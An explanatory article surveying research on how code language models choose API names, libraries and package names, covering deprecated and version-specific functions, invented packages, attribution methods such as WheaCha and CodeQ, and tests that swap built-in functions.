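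The comparison is more convincing for Cyclopts, a library whose tested version was newer than the models' training data. Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the library's signatures, so they knew it had received the information. Accuracy on the ranking test then rose from 14.8% to 37.4%, but the instruction test did not detect the new information, and accuracy on it fell from 8.8% to 0.0%.

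Ranking shows only that the model prefers the right name to a short list of alternatives, which is easier than producing the name. Liu and colleagues leave open whether this preference leads to programs that run.

### Rare functions

PyINK weights obscure and famous functions equally, and its results do not show how accuracy depends on the number of training examples. CloudAPIBench, introduced by Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measures this for cloud services. It contains 622 tasks using functions from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Each prompt has the imports, some variables and a comment describing what the function should do, and stops just before the call. The model's call counts as valid if its arguments fit the target function's signature.

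The researchers counted how often each function occurs in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. StarCoder2 models were trained on it. For the other models it is a stand-in for training data that outsiders can't inspect. The table gives the percentage of valid calls by number of occurrences:

| Model | 101 or more | 11 to 100 | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.39 | 37.33 | 11.61 |
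| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78 | 57.33 | 24.72 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24 | 70.00 | 34.83 |
| GPT-4o | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 |

All twelve models show this pattern. The 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 scored about four points higher than the 3-billion-parameter version on common functions, but more than twice as high on rare ones. A test limited to popular functions would therefore understate the difference between models. Frequency may not be the only cause, since a rare function can also be newer or harder to call. Jain and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by choosing functions of varied complexity within each group.

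They also added documentation to the prompt, which separates knowing a function's name from knowing how to use it. StarCoder2-3B wrote valid calls in 41.80% of all tasks without help and in 52.73% when the prompt gave the right function's name. Adding the function's required and optional arguments raised this to 86.82%. For this model, at least, finding the name was a smaller part of the difficulty than getting the arguments right, which PyINK doesn't test.

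### Deprecated functions

When a library renames a function, the old and new names both remain in public code, and a model learns both. PyTorch replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, then replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 145 pairs of old and new names. They found 9,022 real functions that used an old name and 19,103 that used a new one, cut each function just before the line with that name, and had seven models write the next line.

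The models' choice of name depended heavily on the surrounding code. Among completions that used either the deprecated name or its replacement, the models chose the deprecated one 70% to 90% of the time in code that originally used it, and 9% to 18% of the time in code that originally used the replacement. The overall rate of 25% to 38% therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind the researchers happened to find. It also excludes most completions, since only 9% to 23% used either name.

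Wang and colleagues also added up the log-probabilities of each name's tokens in the six open models. The deprecated name was significantly more likely in older code, and the replacement was more likely in newer code. A longer name such as `torch.linalg.lstsq` tends to have a lower total because it has more tokens, but length cannot explain this reversal, which is good evidence that the models' predictions depend on something in the surrounding code.

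It is less certain what the models are responding to. The researchers point to other variables and function calls typical of older or newer programs. Since all the prompts came from public repositories, a model may also have seen the exact function in training and be recalling its next line.

### Functions that differ between versions

Some projects have good reason to stay on an old library version, so the newest name is not always the right one. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on a total of 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to complete real calls, name a function from a description, and list all its parameters. The researchers compared stable functions, which kept the same signature in every version, with evolving ones, which appeared, disappeared or changed.

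GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on stable functions and 86.1 on evolving ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4, and Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters scored 80.2 and 68.9. Today's models thus do far better on API names than PyINK's models did, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The gap between stable and evolving functions widened towards the latest versions. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their PyTorch scores, but the gap still widened.

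Cipollone and colleagues' detailed results include exceptions to the deficit they describe as consistent across libraries and tasks. In completing NumPy calls, GPT-4.1 scored 75.8% on stable functions and 77.0% on evolving ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 65.9% and 72.3%. They don't report accuracy by frequency, so some of the overall gap might be because newer functions appear less often in training data.

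Adding a description of the function to the prompt raised accuracy on real calls by 10 to 20 points. Stating the library version brought no further gain, and the researchers call current models largely "version-oblivious". However, that comparison covers only the choice of function name, and very few wrong names belonged to another version (at most 2.5% of predictions on evolving functions), so stating the version could have corrected few errors. Most wrong names were real functions that did not fit the task, or names that had never existed.

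Confusion between versions was more common for parameters. When GPT-5.1 listed the parameters of PyTorch functions whose signatures had changed, 12.2% of its answers belonged to another version and 26.3% appeared in no recorded version. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.3% and 6.5%. Every prompt stated the version, so the test cannot measure whether stating it helps.

All these tests compare names or arguments with a reference. Running the code is stricter in some respects, because a plausible call can still fail or return the wrong result. *GitChameleon 2.0* runs hidden tests on 328 problems from 26 libraries, mostly with versions released between 2021 and 2023. Its creators chose versions that most of the models could have seen in training, so the main difficulty is picking the right one. But running the code can miss a deprecated function that still works, while comparing names would catch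 it.

*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces VersionExec, a newer set of tests that also runs each program under a particular library version. Its creators had GPT-5.4 solve candidate tasks, ran each solution with an old and a new version of the libraries, and discarded the tasks whose solutions worked with both. This concentrates the set on difficult cases, so scores do not estimate how often version errors occur in ordinary work. The set also keeps tasks whose solutions failed with both versions, possibly because of an ordinary programming mistake.

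## Which libraries models choose when none is named

Most tests of API names tell the model which library to use, but an ordinary programming request may only describe a task and leave the choice to the model. That choice depends partly on what the model has learned about the task and partly on its tendency to import popular libraries whatever the task.

### What eight models imported

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) studied these choices in eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small open model Mistral-7B, in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*. They took their tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems with reference solutions. They removed any task whose description mentioned an external library (one that doesn't come with Python) used in its solution, which left 525. Every prompt ended with the instruction "Choose,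 import and use at least one external library", and each model answered each prompt three times. They counted a library as used for a task if at least one of the three responses imported it.

All eight models imported NumPy, pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts) most often, and each used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The reference solutions for these BigCodeBench tasks use only 34 libraries, with the same three most common. Twist and colleagues interpret the models' results as a lack of diversity, since Python has thousands of popular libraries. However, a model that copied the library choices in the reference solutions would produce the same pattern, so these totals are better evidence about BigCodeBench than about the models.

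A comparison task by task is more informative. The reference solution uses NumPy in 220 tasks and does not use it in the other 305:

| Model | Imported NumPy, of 220 tasks with it in the reference | Imported NumPy, of 305 tasks without it | Share of the model's NumPy tasks without it in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 181 | 133 | 42.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 181 | 122 | 40.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 188 | 152 | 44.7% |
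| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 206 | 165 | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 182 | 143 | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 155 | 83 | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-67B | 130 | 76 | 36.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 149 | 94 | 38.7% |

The last column shows where the paper's headline figure of "up to 45%" comes from. Its denominator is the number of tasks for which a model imported NumPy, which for Claude 3.5 Haiku is 206 + 165 = 371. Haiku imported NumPy for 165 of the 305 tasks without NumPy in the reference, or 54%. Twist and colleagues also report that NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of those 305 tasks (63%). No single model reached 192, so this count must combine all eight models and include every task where at least one of the 24 responses imported NumPy.

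The table also contains evidence of a learned association between tasks and libraries. Every model imported NumPy far more often when the reference did. DeepSeek-LLM, for example, imported it in 59% of those tasks and 25% of the others. A high base rate alone would not produce that difference. The contrast is much sharper for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, which the models imported for 75 to 90 of the 98 tasks whose reference uses it and for only 4 to 7 of the other 427. So the models did not import data science libraries indiscriminately. The extra imports were mainly of NumPy, with fewer of pandas and Matplotlib.

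### From a preference to an association

A program that imports a library missing from the reference solution may still be correct. For example, it can compute an average with NumPy instead of Python's own `statistics` module. Twist and colleagues call the extra imports overuse, but counting imports can't show whether they made the programs worse.

The prompt may have caused some of the extra imports, because it required an external library even where Python's own modules would do. To check this, the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder with three other wordings. One made external libraries optional, one didn't mention them, and one specified the standard library unless something else was strictly necessary. Only the last clearly reduced external imports, and those that remained came from the same familiar group of libraries. This answers that concern well for these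 two models, but the test measured overall import rates, so it doesn't show how much of the extra NumPy use remained under each wording.

Five more prompts avoided both problems because they had no reference solution and did not request an external library. Each requested the initial Python code for a project, such as "a backend API web server", and every model answered it 100 times. For a database project, every model used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of responses. For a web scraper, they all always used Requests and BeautifulSoup. Flask appeared in 88% of the web server responses and FastAPI, a newer alternative, in 9%. Some choices differed between models. For distributed computing, Qwen2.5-Coder always used Ray, while Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B always used Dask. A different description of the same project might change these percentages.

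Twist and colleagues conclude that models prefer established libraries to newer ones with faster-growing communities. They measured that growth with GitHub stars up to December 2024, which is after the models' training data ends. A newer library usually has fewer examples in that data, so the preference may simply reflect how often each library appears there. Testing this would require counts of each library in the training data, which the developers of most of these models have not published.

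Sampling temperature may also affect which libraries models choose. The open models used fewer libraries for the projects, but they also ran at lower default temperatures (0.6 to 0.7, against 1.0 for the closed models). The researchers varied the temperature for two models but recorded only the choice of programming language, so the experiment doesn't show whether temperature explains the difference in libraries. Qwen2.5-Coder's range of languages hardly changed, and GPT-4o-mini's widened a little. For one project, GPT-4o-mini's use of Python fell from 100% to 65% at a temperature of 1.5, while only 1% of responses used JavaScript. About a third of the responses therefore had no recorded language, and many may have been unusable.

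The study also does not show at which stage of training a preference arose. After learning to predict text, a chat model is trained further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its output. If those examples often use NumPy, this stage could strengthen the model's preference for it. Twist and colleagues mention this possibility but did not compare any model with its version from before that stage.

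### Recommended and actual choices

One might expect to learn a model's preferences more cheaply by asking for them. Twist and colleagues asked each model to list the best libraries for the five projects in order, averaged the ranks over three answers, and compared the result with how often the model had used each library. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of libraries. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same library first, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n libraries, and no ties,

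τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The researchers used a variant, τ_b, that adjusts the denominator for ties. They treated libraries missing from a ranking as tied for last place.

Only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and project showed a statistically significant correlation between the recommendation and usage rankings, with values from 0.41 to 0.73. Five of the nine were for the web scraper. Twist and colleagues interpret this as low consistency, but the method misses some agreement. On the database project, all eight models recommended SQLAlchemy first and almost always used it, yet none of the correlations was significant. If a model uses only one library, all the others tie for last place in the usage ranking. Even when that library is also the first recommendation, τ_b for n libraries is only √(2/n), or 0.63 for five and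 0.45 for ten. Under the usual test, this is not significant at the 5% level for any number of libraries.

Comparing each model's first recommendation with the library it used most is simpler and shows some contradictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended TensorFlow for deep learning but used PyTorch in every response. Qwen2.5-Coder recommended Dask for distributed computing but always used Ray. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked FastAPI above Flask for a web server but used Flask three times as often.

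The mismatch was larger for programming languages. Twist and colleagues chose five projects for which they consider Python a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform, and didn't specify a language. A model's first recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of 40 combinations of model and project. The model often wrote Python instead. For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder, the two matched in 3 of 10 cases, but in 23 of 30 when the prompt told the models to reason about the language or rank the options before writing code.

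A recommendation is therefore weak evidence of which library a model will use when it writes code directly. The model may draw on articles that compare tools when it ranks libraries but on other programs when it writes code, and these two kinds of text can favour different libraries. Hu and Levy's results for English grammar support the same conclusion. Asking for code and counting the imports is a more direct way to find out which library a model will import.

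### Invented functions and parameters

Models sometimes choose a library, function or parameter that does not exist. As in the PyINK tests on unseen libraries, a plausible made-up name suggests that the model has learned how programmers form names, even if not which ones are real.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) defines a library hallucination as code that conflicts with the facts about a library. The code may use a library, function or parameter that does not exist, or a data type that the library's definition rules out. A syntax error does not count, because it breaks a rule of the language itself.

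Their examples show that such errors can have different causes. One model passed a parameter called `punctuation_pattern` to scikit-learn's `CountVectorizer`. The real parameters include `token_pattern`, so the invented name follows the library's style, which suggests that the model had learned a naming pattern. Another program gave `pd.DataFrame` a `suffixes` parameter, which belongs to the pandas `merge` function. A third called `tf.Session()`, which was standard in TensorFlow 1 but is missing from TensorFlow 2. That model had probably learned a fact that later went out of date, as with the deprecated functions in tests of API names.

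Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran code from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on three sets of tasks and counted four kinds of Python error as signs of hallucination. Their abstract gives a range of 8.1% to 40% of responses, but in the detailed results, 8.1% is a share of GPT-4's errors on DS-1000, a set of data science tasks. Since 23% of GPT-4's programs failed to run there, this would be about 2% of all its responses. For the three small open models, the paper also gives rates over all responses, which range from 5.4% to 22.2%.

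In a manual check of 600 failures, ambiguous task descriptions or requirements explained more than a third of the apparent hallucinations on two of the three sets, but only 1.1% on the third, DS-1000. For example, a task might say "dataset", and the model would write code for a pandas table when the test supplied a NumPy array.

### Invented packages

Whole packages are easier to check because Python and JavaScript each have a central public registry (PyPI and npm). Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models for *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). Of the 2.23 million package names in those samples, 19.7% were in neither registry, including 205,474 distinct invented names. The three GPT models invented names at an average rate of 5.2%, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

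Only 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages the original task would require. These questions imitate a programmer asking for help after an import fails. Many of the names in these figures therefore come from the models' answers, which can differ from what the models write in a program.

Further tests on four of the models help show whether the invented names are learned or random. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. A name that keeps recurring is unlikely to be the result of random sampling. Very high temperatures raised the rates of invented names sharply, to 31.8% for GPT-3.5, but preventing the models from choosing unlikely tokens did not lower them. *Evaluating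 Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly found that greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, reduced the average rate for Python only from 24.7% to 19.3%. Many invented names thus consist of the tokens the model considers most probable.

Besides naming patterns, the models had some information about which package names were real. When Spracklen and colleagues asked whether a given name was a valid Python package, three of the four models identified more than 75% of their own invented names as invalid, even though they had produced those names when writing code. The fourth, CodeLlama, tended to call every name valid. The other three models' answers may have depended on how familiar a name looked, which would be less specific knowledge than a list of packages.

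A plausible package name may also be the real name of something else. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado found that models repeatedly suggested installing `huggingface-cli`, which was not a package. Lanyado registered a harmless package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. The name looks as if models built it from the pattern "company plus cli" (command-line interface), but it was also a real command that came with a different package, so models had probably seen it many times. Before treating an invented name as evidence of a naming pattern, a researcher should check whether it is a command, a module or a package in another language, and search the training data for it where that data is public.

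### Newer models

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test with the same prompts on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Invented packages made up 3.63% to 5.02% of each model's package mentions, close to the rates for the GPT models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.80%, so the large gap between open and closed models did not appear in this group. Smaller open models may still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, a 2026 comparison of eight models, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 100,896 package names, of which 48,330 were invented.

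Churilov's rates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Churilov took package names from install commands and import lines rather than asking the models which packages they needed. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so some of the models may have seen them in training.

The ranking of the models depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mention but the lowest per response (2.15%), partly because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) uses the number of different modules as its denominator. Given prompts from real users, five models used 403 different Python modules, of which 47 (12%) were invented. This percentage counts a module that appeared once as much as NumPy, so it can't be compared with a rate per mention.

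It is also hard to decide which names count as invented. In Python, the name in an import line can differ from the package's name. For example, `import cv2` loads a package called `opencv-python`. An earlier version of Churilov's paper counted correct imports of this kind as inventions. Removing them, along with other errors such as packages that already existed, lowered every model's invention rate by about a fifth. Python's own modules can also be miscounted because they are not in the registry. In the comparison of inference-time defences, counting them as invented raised the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. The registries also change. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when Churilov's models wrote them, 25 had become registered packages about six months later.

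All five models invented the same 104 package names, and 54 of these differ by one character from a registered name. Many plausible inventions will be close to a real name by chance, because PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, but the models could also have learned the real names imprecisely. A set of made-up names of similar length and style would show how many near matches to expect by chance.

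Churilov suggests two reasons why different models invent the same names: their training data contains the same informal names, and they extend naming conventions too far. The second reason would better fit the idea of a learned pattern, but his example is ambiguous. Models tried to install `@ember/service`, which has the form of an npm package name. Ember, a JavaScript framework, has a module with that name but supplies it only as part of its main package. A model could have copied the name from ordinary import lines and treated it as installable. Most invented names are less widely shared. On average, two of the five models shared about 22% of the distinct names that either had invented, and in the study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of invented names were each invented by only one model.

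### Prompts that raise the rate

The models Churilov tested invented packages more often when the prompts were written by a language model than when they were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help. Invented packages made up 4.79% to 5.44% of mentions for the model-written prompts and 2.28% to 3.10% for the Stack Overflow questions. Wording may explain part of this difference, but the two sets also cover different tasks. Spracklen and colleagues had created the model-written set by giving Llama-2-70B the descriptions of thousands of popular packages and asking for a coding task based on each. Many of these packages serve narrow purposes, and models may have learned fewer real package names for such tasks.

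The topic's age also seems to matter. In the original study, all 16 models had higher rates for Python questions and packages that were popular in 2023, the most recent year. Spracklen and colleagues attribute this partly to the end of the training data. Churilov's newer models still had higher rates on these prompts, although 2023 should be well within their training data. Perhaps these topics remain less common in public code, or the tasks are harder.

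Researchers can also search for prompts that lead models to invent packages. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes HFuzzer, which generates varied coding tasks and found more distinct invented Python packages than an earlier method. Like VersionExec, it selects cases where models fail, so its results do not show how often models invent packages on ordinary requests. Measuring the effect of wording alone would require describing the same task in several ways and comparing the rates.

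## Which part of the input the prediction depends on

A model's choice of library or type can depend on an import, a comment, a variable name or the layout of the code, and researchers can't tell which from the choice alone. To find out, they remove or score pieces of the input, or they edit the input so that only one thing changes. Running a trigger example with and without its cue is a simple case of removal, but it only works if the researcher has already guessed the cue.

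### Separating wheat from chaff

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *WheaCha*, divide a program into "wheat", the part that drives a model's prediction, and "chaff", which is everything else. Their running example is a Java method whose name the model has to guess. In shortened form:

```java
void f(int position) {
    List<Obj> mItems = retQueue();
    // ...
    mItems.add(position, genItem());
    // ...
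    log("Add item;");
}
```

A model called seq-GNN, which receives code partly as a graph, predicts `addItem` for one method with a probability of 0.743. The prediction depends on the fragment `mItems.add()`, called the wheat. The model still predicts `addItem` when given only this fragment, but predicts `retQueue` when given the method without it.

For a program P and a model M, the wheat W must be part of P and satisfy two conditions:

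M(W) = M(P) (W is sufficient)

M(P without W) ≠ M(P) (W is necessary)

A program's wheat must be enough on its own for the model to make the same prediction, and removing it must change that prediction. It must also be the shortest such fragment, since otherwise the whole program would count as its own wheat. The line `log("Add item;")` shows why the first two conditions are both needed. On its own it makes the model predict `addItem`, but deleting it from the full method hardly changes the probabilities. Input reduction, an older approach, deletes pieces of a program for as long as the prediction stays the same. It doesn't check whether removing the remaining fragment from the full program changes the prediction, so it could easily end with the log message. Wang and colleagues examined one such tool, Sivand, and report that removing the features it had found almost never changed a prediction.

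A program of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible fragments, too many to try, so the search begins with single statements, then tries pairs and triples, until it finds a set that is sufficient and necessary. In more than a million programs, it never needed more than three statements. The search then tries deleting each token in those statements. If a deletion breaks one of the conditions, it replaces the token with a word the model has never seen. For example, if `foo.bar` and `foo.unseen` both meet the conditions but `foo` does not, the prediction depends on having some field after the dot, but not on the name `bar`.

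The researchers applied this method to four models that named methods, detected wrongly used variables or wrote documentation. The wheat, the part of the input the prediction depends on, averaged 5.7 to 9.9 tokens, depending on the model and dataset. They call it lexical if every statement in it is a single identifier, and syntactic if at least one contains a larger expression. For seq-GNN, 64% to 78% was lexical. For CodeBERT, 49% was lexical and 51% syntactic. The syntactic group also includes fragments whose effect on the prediction depends heavily on names. In `mItems.add()`, for example, replacing either `mItems` or `add` changes the prediction, and the predicted name consists of little more than those two words.

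At most 2.65% of the wheat was semantic. Wheat counts as semantic only if the model needs certain extra links in the graph, such as one from a variable to its last assignment. Only two of the models receive such links, so the figure does not apply to CodeBERT.

None of the tasks involved libraries or types. The words in a method's body are reasonable evidence for the method's name, but relying on words is a weaker strategy for predicting types, because a variable of any type can have any name.

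### Attribution scores

Attribution methods give each token a score for its importance instead of dividing the program in two. Integrated Gradients, one of the best known, starts from a blank input b and moves gradually to the real input x. Along the way, it adds up how strongly the model's output F responds to each component of the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

SHAP, another common method, estimates how much a token contributes to the prediction on average when it is added to different combinations of the other tokens. Some researchers instead examine the model's attention weights, which control how much information each position receives from the others.

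Wang and colleagues checked whether all of a program's wheat was among its highest-scoring tokens. These are the percentages of programs for which it was, for seq-GNN:

| Method | Top 10% of tokens | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.74 | 10.17 | 25.54 |
| SHAP | 6.12 | 12.02 | 60.58 |
| Attention | 41.36 | 51.27 | 60.14 |

In the right-hand column, Integrated Gradients did worse than chance. Seq-GNN's wheat averaged about eight tokens in this comparison, and a random ranking would put all eight in the top 90% about 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the time. Integrated Gradients may have done worse because wheat often contains brackets and dots, which may score very low, and a single missing bracket counts as a failure. At the top 10%, all three methods did better than chance.

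The comparison also treats the wheat as the correct answer. The researchers say they expected a mismatch because wheat and attribution scores rest on different definitions of importance. A high score is a useful hint about where the cue might be, but a researcher still has to remove or replace an import line and run the model again before claiming that a prediction depends on it.

### Sorting cues by programming category

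Explanations of single predictions are hard to combine into a general account of a model. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CodeQ, a framework that finds the tokens behind each prediction and counts them by category, such as punctuation, identifiers or loops.

To explain a predicted token w, CodeQ starts with an empty set r and repeatedly adds the earlier token j that most increases the probability of w:

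r ← r ∪ {j}, where j maximises P(w | r ∪ {j})

The procedure stops when the tokens it has selected are enough to produce the prediction. In one example, the tokens selected for a predicted `else` included `if` and `=`, but also a line break and the word `Python`. The procedure doesn't separately test whether each token is necessary, so it could select a token like the log message in the Java example.

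Khati and colleagues applied CodeQ to codeparrot-small, a model with 110 million parameters, using 400 Python prompts and 30 trials of each. They conclude that the model favours shallow syntactic cues such as indentation over program logic. For the 100 prompts that contained a signature and part of a function's body, CodeQ selected an average of about 69,000 structural tokens and 37,000 punctuation tokens per trial, but only 328 from conditionals and 261 from loops.

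Those counts don't show a preference by themselves. Punctuation is far more common in Python than loop keywords, so a method that picked tokens at random would also select much more of it. Dividing each count by the number of available tokens in that category would be a better test. The median probability was higher for loop tokens than for punctuation (0.092 against 0.058). The largest category was "errors", with about 180,000 tokens. It probably contains code the parser could not analyse because the prompts stopped partway through a function.

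Grouping the tokens into categories also roughly halved the entropy of the explanations, which the researchers take as evidence that the categories capture real structure. But merging outcomes never increases entropy, and merging this many almost always reduces it a great deal. A random grouping of the same size would have helped show how much of the drop came from merging alone.

In a user study, 37 researchers and students marked the tokens they thought responsible for ten outputs. Five were Python completions and five were Java tests from a larger model, BART-large. Khati and colleagues compared the marked tokens, A, with CodeQ's selection, B, using Jaccard similarity:

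J(A, B) = (tokens in both sets) / (tokens in either set)

The similarity between the tokens people marked and those CodeQ selected was 0.074 for the completions and 0.306 for the tests. The researchers interpret this as a gap between how people and models reason. Part of the gap could come from the different sizes of the sets. If a person marks three tokens and CodeQ selects thirty, including those three, the similarity is 0.1. Eight of the ten outputs also contained errors, and people may find it hard to say which tokens led a model to a wrong answer. When participants saw CodeQ's explanations, 53.6% agreed with those for the completions, which suggests a smaller gap than 0.074 does.

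### Exchanging two function names

Edits can test a more specific claim, because the researcher decides what should happen to the correct answer. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used the fact that Python allows a program to reassign even its built-in functions. A program in the style of their test looks like this:

```python
len, print = print, len

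def show_size(items):
    """Print how many items there are."""
    len(print(items))
```

After the opening line, `print` returns the length and `len` prints, so the last line is correct. The usual `print(len(items))` would print the items and then crash, because it would take the length of `None`.

The researchers took 1,000 functions from GitHub, each of which had a description and used at least two built-in functions. For each one, they wrote a line of code that swapped two of the built-ins. They then compared the probability a model gave to the original body, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave to a body in which the two names were also swapped.

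They tested models from the GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, CodeGen, OPT and FLAN-T5 families, with 80 million to 175 billion parameters. Every model gave the wrong body a higher probability every time, for an accuracy of zero. Since accuracy could not fall any further, they compared the models by their loss:

loss = log(1 + P(wrong body) / P(right body))

The loss is 0.69 when the two bodies are equally likely, and it grows as the model becomes more confident in the wrong one. In the original GPT-3 family, the loss rose steadily as models grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. OPT showed a similar but less regular trend. The larger models did worse here because they were more confident in the same wrong answers.

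This follows fairly naturally from what models learn in training. `print(len(` is very common in real programs and `len(print(` is almost unknown, and a larger model usually predicts such regularities better. The gap between the two probabilities therefore widens unless the larger model also gives much more weight to the reassignment. Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe this as shortcut learning, or reliance on superficial correlations that fail outside the training data. Two model families didn't follow the pattern. Loss changed little with size in the CodeGen family, which had further training on code, and it was lower for the larger of the two Codex models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

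A smaller experiment used functions from external libraries and from the projects themselves. The four original GPT-3 models again chose the wrong body, and confidence increased with model size, but the preference for the wrong body was weaker than with the built-in functions.

An accuracy of zero does not prove that the models ignored the opening line. A double comparison, like the one for `count` and `title`, would test this:

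[log P(right | line) − log P(wrong | line)] − [log P(right | no line) − log P(wrong | no line)]

Suppose the first bracket is −12 and the second is −20. The model still gives the wrong body a much higher probability, but the line has shifted the ratio in favour of the right body by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. The loss alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the line had no effect.

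### Newer models on tests of this kind

The chat models of 2023 did not report the probability of a given text, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both programs and asked which was more likely to be correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models did so 10% to 18% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were consistently picking the more familiar but incorrect program.

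Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, gave the same test to two later models. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.65%, and GPT-4.1-nano, from April 2025, scored 2.80%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1-nano rose to 14.35%, but GPT-4o-mini rose only to 1.90%. The failure therefore persisted in models newer than those of 2023. Both models are small, however, so their scores are poor evidence about large reasoning models.

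Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues ran a related test on stronger models in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025). They wrote formal rules for a small C-like language and asked models to work out the final values of a program's variables. In one version, the rules swap the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` subtracts and `-` adds. Eleven frontier models scored up to 90% under the ordinary rules. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed and the programs became more complex, so the altered meanings may account for only part of the fall. But the models had the new rules in the prompt, and the result makes it unlikely that only small or outdated models have this problem.

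### Edits that keep the program natural

Swapping `len` and `print` produces code that almost nobody would write. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) look for minimal changes to a program that change a model's prediction, and discuss what makes such changes realistic and plausible.

Naturalness is also a requirement for Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* They edited solutions to Python programming problems without changing what the programs did. Some edits renamed variables, either with random strings or by shuffling the existing names. Others reversed a condition and exchanged its two branches, swapped two independent statements, or gave a reused variable a new name from its second assignment onwards. The researchers cut the original and edited solutions at the same place,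 had ten models complete both, and ran the results. The effect of an edit is the average of

|pass after the edit − pass before the edit|,

where a pass is 1 and a failure is 0.

Randomizing variable names had an effect of 12% to 29%, depending on the model and the problems, and reversing conditions had an effect of 16% to 33%. The largest effect, 34%, came from renaming a reused variable. Swapping independent statements leaves the code looking ordinary but still had an effect of 5% to 13%, which gives a rough idea of how much of the other effects might come from making any edit at all. Larger models were generally more stable. On the easier problems, the effect of random names fell from 25% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to 14% for the version with 70 billion.

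Shuffled names reduced performance more than random strings did in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set. A random string only removes a helpful cue, while a shuffled name also adds a misleading one. The test that replaced `np` with `simplejson` could not separate these two effects.

Hooda and colleagues list data types among the concepts a code model should understand, but none of their edits tests whether a model understands data types. Lucchetti and Guha use edits to provoke wrong type predictions, then try to correct those predictions by changing the model's activations.

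### A missing concept or an unfamiliar input

Hooda et al. and Miceli-Barone et al. both conclude that the models they tested lack a real understanding of programs. But a model may have learned the concept and failed to apply it because the edit made the code so unlike its training data.

If a model lacks the concept, it should fail wherever the concept matters, in ordinary code as well as strange code. Hints should help little, and strange edits that don't involve the concept should cause few extra errors. If the model instead fails because the code is unfamiliar, it should make more errors as the edited code becomes rarer, even when the concept stays the same. Strange but irrelevant edits should also cause errors, and hints or a little extra training should help.

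Some of the results fit the second explanation better. In the training data of StarCoder, one of the ten models, `>` is 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Changing a condition from `>` to `<=` lowered the model's success by 16.92%, while the opposite change lowered it by only 1.48%. Both changes involve the same concept, so a model that lacked it should do about equally badly on both. Hooda and colleagues found the same pattern for the other two pairs of operators they checked, though three pairs in one model are not much evidence. The preference for the wrong body was weaker with less standard functions, which also suggests that familiarity matters.

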